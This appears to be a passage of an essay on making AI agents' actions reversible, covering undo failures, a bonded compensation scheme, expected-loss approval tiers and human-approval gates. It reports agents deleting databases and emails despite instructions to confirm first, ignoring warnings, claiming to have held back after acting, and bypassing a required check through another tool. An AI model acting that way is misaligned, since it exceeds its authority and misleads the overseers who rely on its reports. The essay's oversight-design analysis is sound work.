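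Compensation can also get out of hand. On another task with a permanent fault, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. (Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it, so the original might behave differently.)

RAC can also go wrong when the outcome of an action is unclear. Suppose a payment succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. RAC may treat the timeout as temporary and pay again. If it then rolls back, it may leave the first payment in place, because it recorded that call as failed and its rollback is designed to undo completed calls.

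An agent's own log can't establish by itself whether an action went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested such a log with two small models on simulated business software, without any checks of the outside service. Agents using the log recovered from a lost confirmation in 43.9% of the runs they could otherwise complete, compared with 42.8% when they simply tried again.

### A listed undo and a working one

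Listing "cancelFlight" next to "bookFlight" shows that an undo exists. Whether it works depends on the airline accepting and confirming the cancellation, and on the agent having confirmation that the original booking went through. The agent must also carry out the undo correctly, which is harder with a mouse and keyboard than with a single command.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) tested whether agents could return to an earlier state after being put into a wrong one on a simulated desktop. Without explicit instructions to go back, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success. Adding those instructions raised success by an average of about 18 percentage points across the models. Adding a recovery step to whole tasks helped some agents and seemed to hurt others. Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while that of EvoCUA-32B, a specialised model with very weak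 recovery skills, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are small for a test with two runs per setting. In some cases, the agent wrongly assumed it had returned to the earlier state and carried on from the wrong screen.

The expected-loss formula should allow for such failures. Earlier examples set p to 1 when the principal could undo an action alone, which assumes that the undo always works. If the principal can cancel a $300 flight for free within 24 hours and every cancellation works, a mistaken booking costs nothing. If 5% of cancellations fail without anyone noticing, the expected loss is $15 per mistake, and an agent that makes 200 such mistakes a year would lose about $3,000.

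A company can estimate this failure rate before it relies on an undo, just as it can test a database backup by doing a trial restore. It can run the action and its undo many times in a test account, cut the connection at different points, and compare the airline's or bank's own records with the expected result.

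## Recourse: posting a bond for the loss that remains

When an undo leaves a loss behind, the customer usually bears it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with exceptions. It adds that the refund Replit's chief executive promised after the SaaStr deletion depended on his goodwill. In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues proposed Recourse, a system in which the company running an agent, its *operator*, locks up money before the agent acts. If the agent makes a mistake, the operator's software first repairs what it can. The locked money, or *bond*, then pays for the remaining loss.

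### What the operator commits to

The operator registers a contract for each type of action it wants to cover, such as deleting rows in one part of a database. The contract sets the scope, the recovery method, the losses covered, the evidence required, the deadlines and a formula for the payout. The bond sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under fixed rules, so neither the operator nor the customer can withdraw it alone. A new action may run only if the bond covers all open claims plus the most the new action could cost.

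Recovery comes before payment because it makes the loss easier to measure. Somebody would have to estimate what 5,000 missing orders are worth before a restore, but afterwards they can count the orders that didn't come back.

Bindschaedler and colleagues divide actions into three classes:

| Class | Example | Treatment of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Saving a new version of a file | The operator's software undoes it, and no bond is necessary |
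| Compensable | Deleting too many rows when a snapshot exists | Restore what the snapshot holds, then pay for the covered loss |
| Excluded | Leaking data or making an irreversible transfer | No cover, so the action needs strict approval beforehand |

The bond excludes leaks even if the contract caps the operator's payout. The cap doesn't limit how far a leaked customer list spreads, and nobody can make the list secret again or measure the harm in advance.

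The case for excluding every irreversible transfer is weaker. If an agent sends $50 to the wrong wallet, both sides know the loss exactly, and $50 from the bond would replace it. Fraud may be a better reason to exclude such transfers, since a customer could trick the agent into paying a friend and then claim the same sum from the bond.

### A deletion, step by step

The paper's main example is an agent that deletes too much from a PostgreSQL database. The contract covers deletions within one named section of the database, and the recovery method is to restore a snapshot. The payout is capped at $1,000 and depends on how many rows are lost and how long the downtime lasts. The operator posts a $10,000 bond, ten times the cap.

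The other figures here are invented. Suppose the contract pays $2 per lost row and $3 per minute of downtime, and the agent deletes 5,000 of an online shop's orders by mistake. The latest snapshot, taken at noon, contains 4,800 of them. The other 200 arrived after that, so the shop loses them. Restoring the snapshot takes the database offline for 90 minutes. The payout is 200 × $2 + 90 × $3 = $670.

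Before the bond pays, the claim has to pass several checks:

| Check | What it means here | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The deleted rows were in the named section | No cover |
| Evidence | The database host signed the record | Arbitration |
| Recovery | The restore produced a valid record by the deadline | Arbitration |
| Residue | The contract covers the lost rows, and no data leaked | No cover |
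| Payout | The row count and downtime are in the agreed format | Arbitration |
| Bond | The locked money covers the maximum payout | Arbitration |

The paper is less clear about what happens when the loss exceeds the cap. With six hours of downtime, the formula would give a loss of $1,480. The payout rule pays at most $1,000, so the shop would bear the remaining $480. But the paper's routing tests treat a loss beyond the cap as excluded, which seems to mean that the shop would get nothing through the ordinary process. The two people who labelled the test cases initially disagreed about this one, so a customer would want the contract to state which rule applies.

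The downtime payment also doesn't cover some interval harm. If nobody notices the deletion for four days, the shop gets no payment for those days because the database stays online, even though its staff can't find the orders.

A better backup may help more than a larger bond. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran scripted mistakes on four database systems. The minimum backup each vendor recommends was enough to recover every tracked row that was lost. For PostgreSQL, this meant a full copy plus a log of later changes. With such a log, the shop could probably have recovered the 200 orders too, which would have cut the payout to $270.

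The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. When Kaya and colleagues gave small AI models live tasks, 392 trials ended in a permanent loss. In 215 of those, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored beside the original. One task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy.

### Whose signature counts

Someone has to confirm the row count and the downtime, and the agent can't be relied on to report them. In at least 20% of the trials where an agent caused damage, Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. The operator has a reason to understate the loss, and the customer has a reason to exaggerate it.

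How a claim is handled depends on who can confirm the record behind it. If the infrastructure provider signed the record, or anyone can check it against public data, the claim can go through routine settlement. If only the operator's software signed it, the claim goes to arbitration. If the customer's account is unsupported, the contract's default applies.

This makes the database host a necessary third party, because it has to keep the snapshot available and sign a record of what happened. The host may have little to gain from signing. Recourse also requires the operator to confirm the recovery method before the agent acts, so a customer who, like docrocket-mad, could only hope for a copy from the host's emergency backups couldn't use it.

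Bindschaedler and colleagues haven't tested the system with a real host's signature. They ran a database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service on a single machine that the operator controlled, so only the operator's side signed the records. Their current software can't collect signatures from hosts. For now, claims about a private database would have to go to arbitration, which is slower and costs more.

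### When it pays to challenge a claim

In routine settlement, a claim succeeds unless someone challenges it during a fixed period. The claimant posts a deposit, separate from the operator's bond, and anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it by posting a deposit too.

In the paper's model, a challenger who wins takes the claimant's deposit, b, and one who loses forfeits their own, d. Checking the claim costs c. If q is the probability that the challenge succeeds, then

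**expected gain = qb − (1 − q)d − c**

A challenge is worthwhile when q is greater than (d + c)/(b + d). If each deposit is $100 and checking costs $10, the threshold is 110/200, or 55%.

The real threshold is higher because Recourse's dispute system, from the blockchain project UMA, gives a successful challenger only half of the loser's deposit, according to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*. The system keeps the other half so that a cheat who is about to be caught can't challenge their own claim and get all the money back. With the same deposits, the threshold becomes 110/150, or 73%.

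The operator has more reason to object than an outsider, because a successful challenge also saves the payout. An operator should challenge a false $670 claim even if it expects to win only 14% of the time. A customer with an honest claim may therefore face a challenge even when the operator's case is weak, although the operator would lose its deposit and pay the arbitration fee if the challenge failed.

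Someone honest must also check claims and challenge the false ones. In a simulation with inflated claims and no challenger, losses rose to about five times the normal level. In another, where dishonest challengers controlled half of the disputes, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. UMA's default challenge period is two hours, so a false claim made on a Friday evening could become final before anyone checks it. UMA's guide suggests a longer period for insurance contracts, because payouts are rare, large and not usually urgent.

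### What the simulation measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared Recourse with other arrangements on simulated database work with deliberately added faults. They measured harm in units of roughly one deleted row.

| Arrangement | Harm before recovery | Restored | Paid for | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks only | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission checks and local recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
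| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Escrow held by one company | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Across ten versions of the simulation, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local recovery. The margin covers chance variation within the simulation but not differences between the simulation and a real company.

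Payments covered 1,198 units, less than half of the table's fall from 5,000 units to 2,470. The other 1,332 came from Recourse refusing to run some of the harmful actions. Payments alone would have reduced the total by 24%. The refusals may be just as valuable, but an operator could add similar admission checks without posting a bond. The comparison with the human-approval row is also unfair, because nobody there tried to restore anything after a mistake.

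In a separate test, raising the bond from half the payout cap to the full cap reduced the uncompensated loss from 6,260 units to 4,760. Raising it further made no difference, because the cap still limited each payment.

The extra money is for several failures at once. A bond of ten times the cap covered eight failures at once in full but ran short at 16. Simultaneous failures could easily matter for AI agents, since a faulty update might cause the same mistake for every customer on the same night. Insurers similarly worry that one AI model could cause losses at many organisations, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

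Bonds in other industries have often been too small. In 2019, the US government's audit office, GAO, reported that federal bonds for oil and gas wells averaged $2,122 per well and hadn't prevented operators from leaving the government with clean-up costs. One reason was that the minimum bond for a single lease had stayed at $10,000 since 1960. The government raised the minimums in 2024, but Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a campaign group, reports that a rule proposed in June 2026 could reverse the increase. Recourse checks that the bond covers the payout cap, but not that the cap is close to the real loss.

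### What the blockchain adds

Recourse and the escrow held by one company produce identical results because Bindschaedler and colleagues gave them the same payout rule. The blockchain changes who has to be trusted. The smart contract releases the bond once a claim succeeds, so the operator can't keep it by refusing to pay. Outsiders can challenge a claim without a company's permission, and the record of past claims survives if the operator closes.

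Some of this is possible without a blockchain. A bank or law firm independent of both sides could hold the bond and pay it out under a contract, although the customer would then have to trust that firm. The blockchain also can't verify whether a record is true, and the operator still runs the software that classifies actions, carries out the recovery and stores the evidence.

Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that the network fee for an uncontested claim would be $278 on Base, a network built on Ethereum. That is 28% of the $1,000 cap. At the price they measured on Base's test network, the same claim would cost about 6 cents, although they describe it as less than one cent. The $278 is based on an assumed price that is probably far too high. Hua and colleagues paid less than a cent on Base's main network to record a whole session of an agent's work. Recording a session takes less computing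 than settling a claim, but the difference is too small to explain a fee tens of thousands of times lower.

Locking up the bond probably costs more. If the operator could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a $10,000 bond costs $500 a year. Before arbitration fees, that is 5 cents per deletion for an operator that makes 10,000 deletions a year, but $10 per deletion for one that makes only 50.

### Payment is not restoration

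Even with the $670, the shop doesn't know who placed the 200 missing orders. The money also doesn't go to those customers, who aren't parties to the contract and may wait weeks for a parcel. *Theories of compensation* (Goodin, 2010) describes the moral function of compensation as righting what would otherwise be wrongful injuries. By that standard, a payment to the shop does nothing to right its customers' injuries unless the shop passes the money on.

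In the expected-loss formula, the bond moves part of the residue and interval harm from the principal to the operator without reducing the total loss. This gives the operator a good reason to prevent mistakes, but an operator that earns more than $670 from working carelessly may treat the payout as an ordinary business cost.

The main argument for a bond is that people can more easily permit an action when they know the most they could lose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists the lack of recourse as a barrier that could hinder useful agents. A related proposal, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), gives an agent a risk budget and deducts a cautious estimate of the possible loss before each action. The agent doesn't get the unused part of that deduction back if the action goes well, so it may run out of authority long before its actual losses would justify stopping it.

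This reply is convincing for the operator, because the contract limits the operator's payout but not the customer's loss. If losing the 200 orders costs the shop $20,000, a $1,000 payout leaves it $19,000 worse off. The narrow scope and the working snapshot protect the shop from a very large loss, and it would have both without a bond. The bond is most useful for the modest loss that remains after those precautions.

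Hua and colleagues' scheme avoids measuring the loss by paying the customer a fixed sum when an agent breaks a promise, such as one never to email anyone outside an approved list. It can therefore cover some leaks that Recourse excludes, but the customer gets the same sum whether the email contained a lunch menu or a list of patients. The agent's records also have to show the breach for the customer to be paid. Across three sets of tests, the scheme detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after changes to what some of the agents recorded.

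Ordinary insurance may not cover the remaining loss. Claims Journal reports that if an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat the loss as a cyber event. *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, from the US law firm Fenwick, describes insurers adding AI exclusions to several kinds of policy before the 2026 renewals. Before a company relies on insurance to let an agent act alone, it should check that the policy covers the agent's bad decisions as well as security breaches.

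## Turning degrees of reversibility into action tiers

A company whose agent edits files, books hotels and pays suppliers needs rules that cover all three kinds of action. The scales described so far don't convert into one another, and most of them assign a single rating to an action that could turn out in several ways.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives an action two *reversal budgets*, a best case for the cheapest way back that could work and a worst case for the most a recovery plan could cost. In the paper's example, a shopping agent places an order and then has to get back to having the item in its cart. This costs 3 units if the order hasn't shipped and 12 if it has. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and the agent then has to search again. It will succeed eventually, but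 the worst-case cost has no limit because there is no limit on how many attempts that could take.

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found a possible way to undo 900 of them. Only 383 of those had a known limit on the cost of recovery. For another 506, the recovery plan was sure to work eventually, but its cost had no upper limit. All but two of the 506 came from one set of problems, so the proportion may be very different elsewhere. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking an action if there is no acceptable limit on the worst-case cost of undoing it.

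| Scale | What it measures | How it combines factors | How it treats unknowns | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reachability | Steps needed to get back | Multiplies by γ for each step | Assumes a complete model | The designer, who sets γ |
| Resale gap | Loss from buying and then selling | Averages over future outcomes | Assumes known odds | The market, through its prices |
| Canada's questionnaire | Impact of a whole system | Adds points | Gives the lowest score | The department that wants the system |
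| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Risk of a type of use | Weighs a list of factors | Sets no default | The European Commission |
| Reversibility Classes | Effects of one tool call | Takes the worst effect | Uses the strictest class | Whoever writes the registry |
| POLAR | Undo sequence for a tool call | Takes the weakest step | Blocks the call | The curator |
| Adaptation cost | Cost of changing course mid-task | Adds undo fees and abandoned work | Assumes every tool has a class | The developer and an AI model |
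| Recourse | Loss left after a repair | Applies a formula with a cap | Sends the claim to arbitration or refuses cover | The operator, the host and sometimes an arbitrator |
| Reversal budgets | Cost of the way back | Takes the cheapest or the dearest route | Leaves the action unclassified | Whoever models the task |
| Expected loss | Money lost per mistake | Weights outcomes by probability | Needs an estimate | The principal |

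Every way of combining factors is misleading in some cases. Taking the worst effect or the weakest step ignores quantity. If an agent overwrites a customer's phone number and the old one is on file, the call is restorable. If it overwrites 50,000 customers' numbers in separate calls, each call is still restorable, but repairing them all might take a week.

Adding up points lets many low scores outweigh one high score. Suppose a company scores actions from 0 to 4 on ten questions. Destroying the only copy of a contract might get 4 for irreversibility and 0 for everything else, a total of 4. An ordinary hotel booking that gets 1 on every question would total 10 and look more dangerous.

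A rare disaster can have the same expected loss as a regular expense. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $1,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000. A business with $200,000 in the bank can afford to lose $1,000, but losing $1 million would bankrupt it.

A strict worst-case rule avoids that problem but allows very little. Under it, the shopping agent couldn't order a pair of socks without asking. It therefore makes sense to set two limits, one on the expected loss and a much higher one on the worst case.

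### How often the question comes up

Anthropic's figure is that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would need a person to decide on about eight of them, which sounds manageable. But the figure doesn't measure how many actions are costly to reverse. The other 99.2% could include both a file edit and a booking with a $99 cancellation fee.

Claude labelled the sampled calls and could answer that something was impossible to infer. Anthropic compared the results with internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff couldn't read the calls. Claude also couldn't reliably tell a real action from a test.

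Counting calls gives the most weight to agents that make the most calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task. Suppose a coding agent makes 950 calls, all reversible, and a customer-service agent makes 50, of which eight are emails to customers. The share of irreversible calls is 0.8% for the two agents combined, but 16% for the customer-service agent.

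The replay by Waghmare and Sufi, which used mostly customer-service and office tasks, gives a much higher figure. In the runs without an attack, their session guard would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. The guard also stops calls that are merely costly to undo, so the two figures measure different things. A company would do better to count a week of its own agents' calls than to rely on either figure.

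### Can the agent decide when to stop?

If irreversible actions are rare, a company could rely on the agent to recognise them and stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

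The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have completed. They refused tasks that involved changing something about as often (63.0%) as tasks that only involved getting information (62.0%).

In the tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, agents saw the warning and carried on in 74% of the failures. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then said it had held back.

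All 17 models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may well do better, but more capable models didn't always show more restraint. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

A written instruction to ask first isn't a reliable approval gate either. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* describes a user who told an agent to "confirm before acting" while it cleaned up her inbox. In February 2026 the agent deleted hundreds of emails without asking, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. An approval gate has to be in the software between the agent and its tools, where the agent can't skip it.

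### A procedure for assigning a tier

Someone at the company can work through seven steps for each kind of action.

1. Name the principal and write down which recovery tools it has.
2. List every effect of the action, including effects on other people.
3. Find the way to undo it, who controls that, and when it expires.
4. Run a drill to measure what the undo costs and how long it takes.
5. Estimate from past records how often any third party cooperates.
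6. State what would remain after a successful undo.
7. Compare the results with cut-offs chosen in advance.

The principal comes first because its recovery tools affect every later step. Who approves an action is a separate matter, since a manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as depending on what the tool does and what a rollback costs in practice, whoever authorises the action.

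*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the list of effects describe an undo by its consequences instead of by the command. Reverting a file on a programmer's computer, for example, doesn't withdraw a release that customers have already installed. The paper also recommends giving each action an identifier, so that an affected outsider can report it without access to the company's systems. This could shorten the time to restore, because a customer is often the first to notice a wrong price or address.

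Disaster planning has two measures that suit the drill. The *recovery time objective* is the longest a service may be unavailable after a failure. The *recovery point objective* is how much recent work a business is prepared to lose, measured in time. A shop that backs up its orders every hour and takes three hours to restore them can meet a recovery point objective of one hour and a recovery time objective of three. In the expected-loss formula, the recovery time objective limits the repair part of T, and the recovery point objective limits part of the residue.

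Both are only targets, so the company still has to check that it can meet them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends testing rollback procedures every quarter and recording the results.

Agent mistakes need a harder recovery drill than server failures. A server failure is usually obvious at once, so a shop with hourly backups can restore the latest one and lose at most an hour of orders. If an agent corrupts some records on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday, every backup made since the mistake contains it. The shop must either restore the last backup from before the mistake and lose three days of good work, or find and undo the agent's changes one by one. A realistic drill should start with a mistake that is several days old.

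A few successful drills are weaker evidence than they seem. As a rough rule, after n drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 5% after 60 drills.

The same caution applies to cooperation. If banks and suppliers returned 18 of a company's last 20 mistaken payments, the obvious estimate of p is 0.9, but the 95% range runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. Using the lower end is safer for an agent that will make many payments under one rule.

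Published research offers few figures to use instead. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that the research focuses more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes in it.

### Choosing the cut-offs

Asking a person costs time and catches only some mistakes. Let m be the chance that an action is a mistake, r the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, E the expected loss from a mistake and a the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

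**m × r × E > a**

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are mistakes, reviewers catch half of them, and each request takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, worth $2. Asking is then worth the reviewer's time if E is more than $2 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $400.

A small online shop might use that figure in the following rules. The other limits are invented, and a larger business could afford higher ones.

| Tier | Expected loss per mistake | Worst case |
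|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Up to $20 | Up to $200 |
| Notify | Up to $400 | Up to $5,000 |
| Ask | More than $400 | More than $5,000, or no known limit |
| Must not act | Any | Likely serious harm to someone's health, safety or rights before anyone can correct it |

An action must meet both limits to qualify for either of the two lighter tiers. If nobody knows how to undo it, it belongs in "ask" until somebody finds out. This rule follows the cautious default in Reversibility Classes.

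### Six actions

The table applies these rules to six actions by the shop's agents. All the figures are invented. The chance that an undo is available in time and works is p, which accounts for technical failures and late discovery as well as refusals.

| Action | C | Interval harm (hT) | p | L | Expected loss | Worst case | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a staff handbook with version history | $2 | $5 | 1 | None | $7 | $7 | Act alone |
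| New payment terms on 2,000 customer records | $120 | $150 | 0.98 | $4,000 | $347 | $4,120 | Notify |
| $600 hotel booking with free cancellation | $5 | $0 | 0.99 | $600 | $11 | $605 | Notify |
| $2,000 payment to a supplier | $60 | $50 | 0.7 | $2,000 | $695 | $2,060 | Ask |
| Public post announcing a discount | $20 | $600 | 1 | None | At least $620 | No known limit | Ask |
| Deletion of a folder, kept for 30 days | $5 | $0 | 0.95 | $3,000 | $155 | $3,005 | Notify |

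The handbook edit is the only action the agent may take without telling anyone. The bulk change stays out of the "ask" tier only because the shop saves the old values first and has practised restoring them. If p were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the expected loss would be $462 and the agent would have to ask.

The hotel booking has a tiny expected loss, but losing $600 would annoy a small shop enough that the agent should at least tell someone about the booking. For the supplier payment, the tier depends on how cautiously the shop interprets its records. If it sets p at 0.9, the expected loss is $305 and the agent need only notify someone, but at the more cautious 0.7 the agent has to ask first.

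The shop can delete a mistaken post easily, but it may have to honour the wrong discount for everyone who ordered in the meantime. The worst case also has no limit, because a post could contain anything, including a customer's personal details. Waghmare and Sufi would put the post in R4, with the same practical result, because a person can still authorise it.

### When the undo window closes

The hotel stops offering free cancellation 48 hours before arrival, which hardly matters for a booking made a month ahead. But suppose the office manager reads the agent's notices only once a week. If the agent books five days before arrival, three days of free cancellation are left, so the manager has a 3 in 7 chance of reading the notice in time. The expected loss is about $350, and the booking stays in the "notify" tier. If the agent books four days ahead, the chance falls to 2 in 7, the expected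 loss rises to about $435, and the agent has to ask first.

The gate must therefore calculate the tier when the action runs. If an agent requests approval on Monday and makes the booking on Wednesday, the free cancellation offered when the person approved it may no longer be available. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve kinds of action, likewise describes a trade as partly reversible while it is still within a cancellation window.

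The deleted folder's tier depends on how often people open it. If staff open it at random times, d days apart on average, the chance that nobody opens it within 30 days is e^(−30/d).

| Average time between openings | Chance that nobody notices within 30 days | Expected loss | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | $155 | Notify |
| 30 days | 37% | About $1,110 | Ask |
| 90 days | 72% | About $2,150 | Ask |

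The agent uses the same command each time, and the storage company always keeps the deleted files for 30 days. If the company kept them for a year, the expected loss from deleting the folder opened every 90 days would fall to about $57, and that deletion would move to the "notify" tier. A notice that somebody reliably reads within 30 days would work just as well.

### A budget for many small actions

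Cheap mistakes can add up, and a tier based on a single edit doesn't account for the total. If the agent makes 2,000 handbook edits a month and 1% are wrong, the shop loses only about $140. But if one misunderstood instruction spoils all 2,000, the loss is $14,000, almost three times the shop's $5,000 limit.

A company could adapt the rule that Bindschaedler and colleagues use to keep open claims from exceeding the bond. It could add up the worst-case losses of the agent's unchecked actions and require approval for any action that would take the total above $5,000. Each hotel booking adds $605, so the agent could have eight unchecked bookings at once, and a ninth would need approval.

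The shop should return the $605 to the budget only when someone confirms the booking is right. If it did so automatically when free cancellation ended, the agent would get its spending power back just as the risk became permanent.

One overall budget won't catch every problem. An agent that needs approval for a $2,000 payment might instead send ten payments of $200 to the same supplier. Each would have a worst case of $260 and an expected loss of about $124, so each would only require a notice. All ten would fit within the $5,000 budget. A separate limit of $1,000 per supplier would stop the agent at the fourth payment.

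Several agents working for the same company should also share a budget. *Agent Reliability Profiles* points out that agents can do things together that none could do alone, and recommends testing the whole system. It describes creating sub-agents and granting credentials to other agents as "amplifying". An administrator can withdraw a credential in seconds, but the agent that received it can make its own mistakes before then. An agent should never be able to raise its own budget without asking.

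### Holding an action back until someone checks it

Better design can move an action to a lower tier. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that delays an agent's effects until the end of a task. The agent changes a private copy of the company's files, and its messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the whole task before applying the changes to the real files and releasing the outbox. If the task fails the check, Cordon discards the copy and releases nothing.

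Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single step would show. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message might contain the key. Cordon records the source of each result, so it can trace the message back to the log.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks designed to lead to a forbidden effect. Without protection, the effect occurred in all 45. Their versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. On two benchmarks of ordinary work, agents using Cordon completed about as many tasks as before. They also finished about a quarter faster, not counting time spent waiting for approval, which could easily be the longest part.

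Cordon holds each message for a period before releasing it. A mistake caught in that period is easy to cancel, but a released message can't be recalled. The online shop could do something similar by holding supplier payments until 5 p.m. while software compares each account number with the invoice. If this catches 80% of mistaken payments at a cost of $5 each, the expected loss falls from $695 to 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $695 = $143. The payment then moves from "ask" to "notify", with no extra request to a person.

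Delaying an action can also cause problems. A held payment may arrive late, and an agent can't leave a hotel booking in an outbox if it needs the confirmation number for its next step.

### Rules in use

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three tiers of oversight. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone. It may take medium-risk actions if it keeps the operator informed, and it needs explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. A gateway applies these rules before each action runs. AWS leaves each customer to decide what counts as low or medium risk, which is hard for actions such as a hotel booking or a bulk change.

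AWS also recommends that if a reviewer doesn't answer within a set time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. Doing nothing is the safe default for most purchases, but not for a flight cancellation when the free period is about to end.

AWS's architecture blog describes another design, which gives an agent more freedom as it builds up good scores and records the state of the system before each action. Good scores are evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes, but they don't make its mistakes easier to undo. A thousand correct file edits are also weak evidence of how the agent will handle its first payment.

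In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code defaulted to the strictest position, requiring users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Cursor, which makes the programming tool used in the PocketOS case, has a small AI model review its agent's commands. The model can open the files involved, because the safety of running a script depends on its contents. When the model blocks a command, it sends the reason to the agent instead of asking the user. This avoids extra requests, but the agent might use the reason to find another way to do the same thing. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. Reviewing files also doesn't show how long a hosting company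 keeps its backups.

### Approval fatigue and missed mistakes

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. cxm.world (2026) reports that Brandwine, who first raised the idea at an AWS conference in 2017, compares this to a new nurse in an emergency department who jumps at every alarm but within months has learned to ignore most of them. Ignoring the alarms does no harm until one of the patients is in real trouble.

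Under the cut-off formula, if tired reviewers catch 10% of mistakes instead of 50%, asking is worthwhile only above $2,000, so the shop should stop asking about its $2,000 supplier payments. But a company that did this would be giving up oversight because it had done it badly. It would do better to drop the least useful requests, so that people review the rest more carefully, or to make the payments easier to recover.

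Requesting approval too rarely is also risky, because it can let attacks through. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a rule that requested approval only for high-severity actions would have left 312 of the 770 successful benign runs uninterrupted, compared with 119 under the session guard. But it would have held only 9 of the 29 attack actions, while the guard held them all.

The guard makes 75% more requests in benign runs, so its reviewers would probably be less attentive. But it would still stop more attacks unless the share of reviewed attacks they caught fell by more than two-thirds, to below 9/29 (31%) of what it would otherwise be. A 75% increase in requests alone seems unlikely to cause such a large drop. A bigger danger is that annoyed users switch the gate off.

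Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, partly because experienced users supervise differently. They auto-approve actions more often, but they also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary is a sensible way to supervise file edits, which a programmer can inspect and undo afterwards. It is much less useful for actions that finish before anyone can react. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the user whose agent was deleting her inbox couldn't stop it from her phone. People can watch and interrupt actions in the two lighter tiers, but a payment or a public post needs to be held until someone approves it.
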